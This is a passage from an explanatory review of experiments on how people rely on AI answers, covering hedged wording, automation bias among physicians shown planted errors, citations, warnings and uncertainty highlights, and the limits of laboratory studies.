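Readers were also much worse calibrated than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. These are old models, but the result shows that a model can have useful information about its own errors that its explanations don't convey.

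The gap in AUROC may be slightly exaggerated, because the formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties and people tend to repeat round numbers such as 90%. If a tenth of the pairs were ties, counting each as half would raise the readers' AUROC by 0.05 and still leave most of the gap.

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations of different lengths. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about nine, just enough for the answer and the model's confidence in it. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answer but no better at telling whether it was correct. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference that could easily be chance. Most participants lacked the expertise to check an explanation of, say, a physics problem, so extra detail probably just made it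 look more competent.

### Wording that expresses doubt

Readers respond to expressions of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I am sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

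In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Within that selection, readers were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than readers of the default explanations. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the reader has no better one. Across those experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

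In an experiment from September 2023, 404 participants in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of them wrong, and for two of these groups the researchers added expressions of doubt to some of the answers. People got 63.9% of the questions right with unhedged AI answers, compared with 74.2% without AI. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", raised accuracy to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's unclear, but", had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

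The hedges also led people to reject some correct answers. For each group, the next table shows the share of people's final answers that were right with hedged and unhedged AI answers.

| Hedge | When the AI was right: unhedged → hedged | When the AI was wrong: unhedged → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

Whether a hedge is worth having therefore depends on how many of the hedged answers are wrong. If *w* is that share, the impersonal hedge gains 15.2 points on the wrong answers and loses 11.7 on the right ones, so it raises accuracy only if

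15.2 × w > 11.7 × (1 − w), or w > 43%

For the first-person hedge, the same calculation gives 26%. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, but they suggest that a product whose answers are usually right could make its users less accurate by hedging every answer.

The impersonal hedge increased the time people spent on a question by about 23 seconds, from 1.84 to 2.23 minutes. The first-person hedge added about 11 seconds, which could be chance. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who used the AI did worse, even with hedges, than people without it, who got 64.7% right.

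### Physicians given faulty advice

Professionals can check a wrong answer against their own knowledge, but this doesn't fully protect them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

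Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and the difference for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points. Only half of the flawed group's recommendations contained errors, so if the other cases were unaffected, the differences on the faulty ones were about 28 and 37 points. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

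The trial's term for this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion uncritically. But the trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine the effect of seeing a wrong recommendation with the effect of not getting a correct one. If correct advice helps, the 14 points overstate how much worse flawed advice is than no advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment on whether wrong advice makes people abandon judgments they would normally get right. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions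 were ratings of the images rather than fluent text, so the result doesn't show whether a language model's prose would mislead radiologists more or less.

AI answers with citations can both help and mislead physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the AI's help, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

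In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. They also accepted correct advice more often when a source seemed to support it, in 77% of cases compared with 34%. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign whether the sources seemed supportive, so cause and effect are uncertain. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. Still, a real court decision cited for a false claim poses the same risk.

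Whether explanations help may depend on whether the reader can follow the reasoning. In an experiment with 101 US radiologists who each assessed 20 cases, a step-by-step explanation improved accuracy the most, while a list of possible diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow wrong advice (*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*). With the model's standard output, accuracy was 5.0 points higher than without AI, but the confidence interval ran from −1.8 to 11.8 (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Written steps give a radiologist something to check against the image. In an earlier trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), by contrast, clinicians shown visual explanations still became less accurate when the AI's advice was systematically biased.

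### General warnings and specific flags

The usual remedy is a permanent notice telling users to check the answer. Regular users already know that AI can be wrong, according to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). They disliked vague phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct instructions such as "double-check for accuracy". The survey measured which wording people liked, and that may not be the wording that makes them check.

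In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested behaviour in a randomised experiment with 400 online participants. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

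One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw the advice with an added sentence that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw it with words highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between that and about 61%. A fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

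| Version of the advice | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Did not follow the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| General warning | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% |
| Answer not stated | 58% | 63% |

The highlights made people more sceptical of wrong advice and apparently of right advice too, although the second change could be chance. Only the general warning improved the ratio of how often people followed right advice to how often they followed wrong advice, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62. The evidence for this improvement is weak, because Bo and colleagues tested the ratio 12 times across the two tasks and only this result passed the usual 5% threshold. In 12 independent tests with no real effect, the chance of at least one such result is 46%. The warning also didn't clearly improve the ratio in the jar task.

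The warning added almost no time. Highlights made people spend significantly longer on the advice, and leaving out the answer nearly doubled the relative time in the jar task. Bo and colleagues expect that a fixed warning may lose its effect as people get used to it, but their participants saw only four pieces of advice, too few to test this.

The highlights were also a poor version of a specific flag, because a word can have a low probability simply when several phrasings would do equally well, as with "large" and "big". The colours therefore marked many words that had nothing to do with the facts. A flag on whole answers did better in a 2026 trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial used six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained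 planted errors. One group also saw a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation, both based on the average rating from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

This is the best evidence so far that a specific flag can improve professional decisions, but the group also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. The researchers also planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, and these may be easier for other models to catch than natural errors, because the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same errors. Several models often share a natural error, so the traffic light could turn green for a wrong diagnosis.

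*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, warns that readers may wrongly assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Errors that the model repeats every time would tend to go unmarked.

Highlights meant to reassure can have a similar effect. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether AI answers to mathematics and reading questions were right. Those who saw highlights linking the answer to facts in the question took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for those who didn't, and recognised more of the correct answers (84% compared with 79%). But they caught only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% without highlights. If a quarter of the answers were wrong, the two groups would have about the same overall accuracy, but the group with highlights would work faster and miss more errors.

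### What laboratory tasks leave out

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they are in many products. Half of the advice was wrong in the 2023 medical experiment and on Bo and colleagues' logic questions, and half of the recommendations were flawed in both trials with AI-trained physicians. Errors that frequent give people reason to stay alert, whereas someone whose assistant has been right 200 times in a row may stop checking. An experiment with six cases is too short to show when that happens.

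The order in which people work also matters. Bo et al. and Chanda et al. had participants commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which makes disagreement easy to notice. Many users instead ask the AI first and never form their own opinion.

The stakes were also low. Bo and colleagues' participants could earn a bonus of at most 26 cents, and a physician who misdiagnoses a written case harms nobody. Real consequences might make people more careful, but physicians in a busy clinic have less time to check than they do in an experiment.

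Steyvers and colleagues told participants in the trivia task not to look up answers, and Bo and colleagues also ruled out outside sources. Experts at work can consult sources, but they may not do so once they have an answer. In the 2023 medical experiment, everyone could search the web. People without AI used their own search for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged AI answers, although the AI answers included links.

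Court records can't fill this gap, because they leave out the errors that lawyers caught before filing. To measure how often experts catch errors, someone would have to plant known errors in real work and count how many the experts miss. A law firm could perhaps do this if it removed the remaining errors before filing, but a hospital could hardly do it in patient care.
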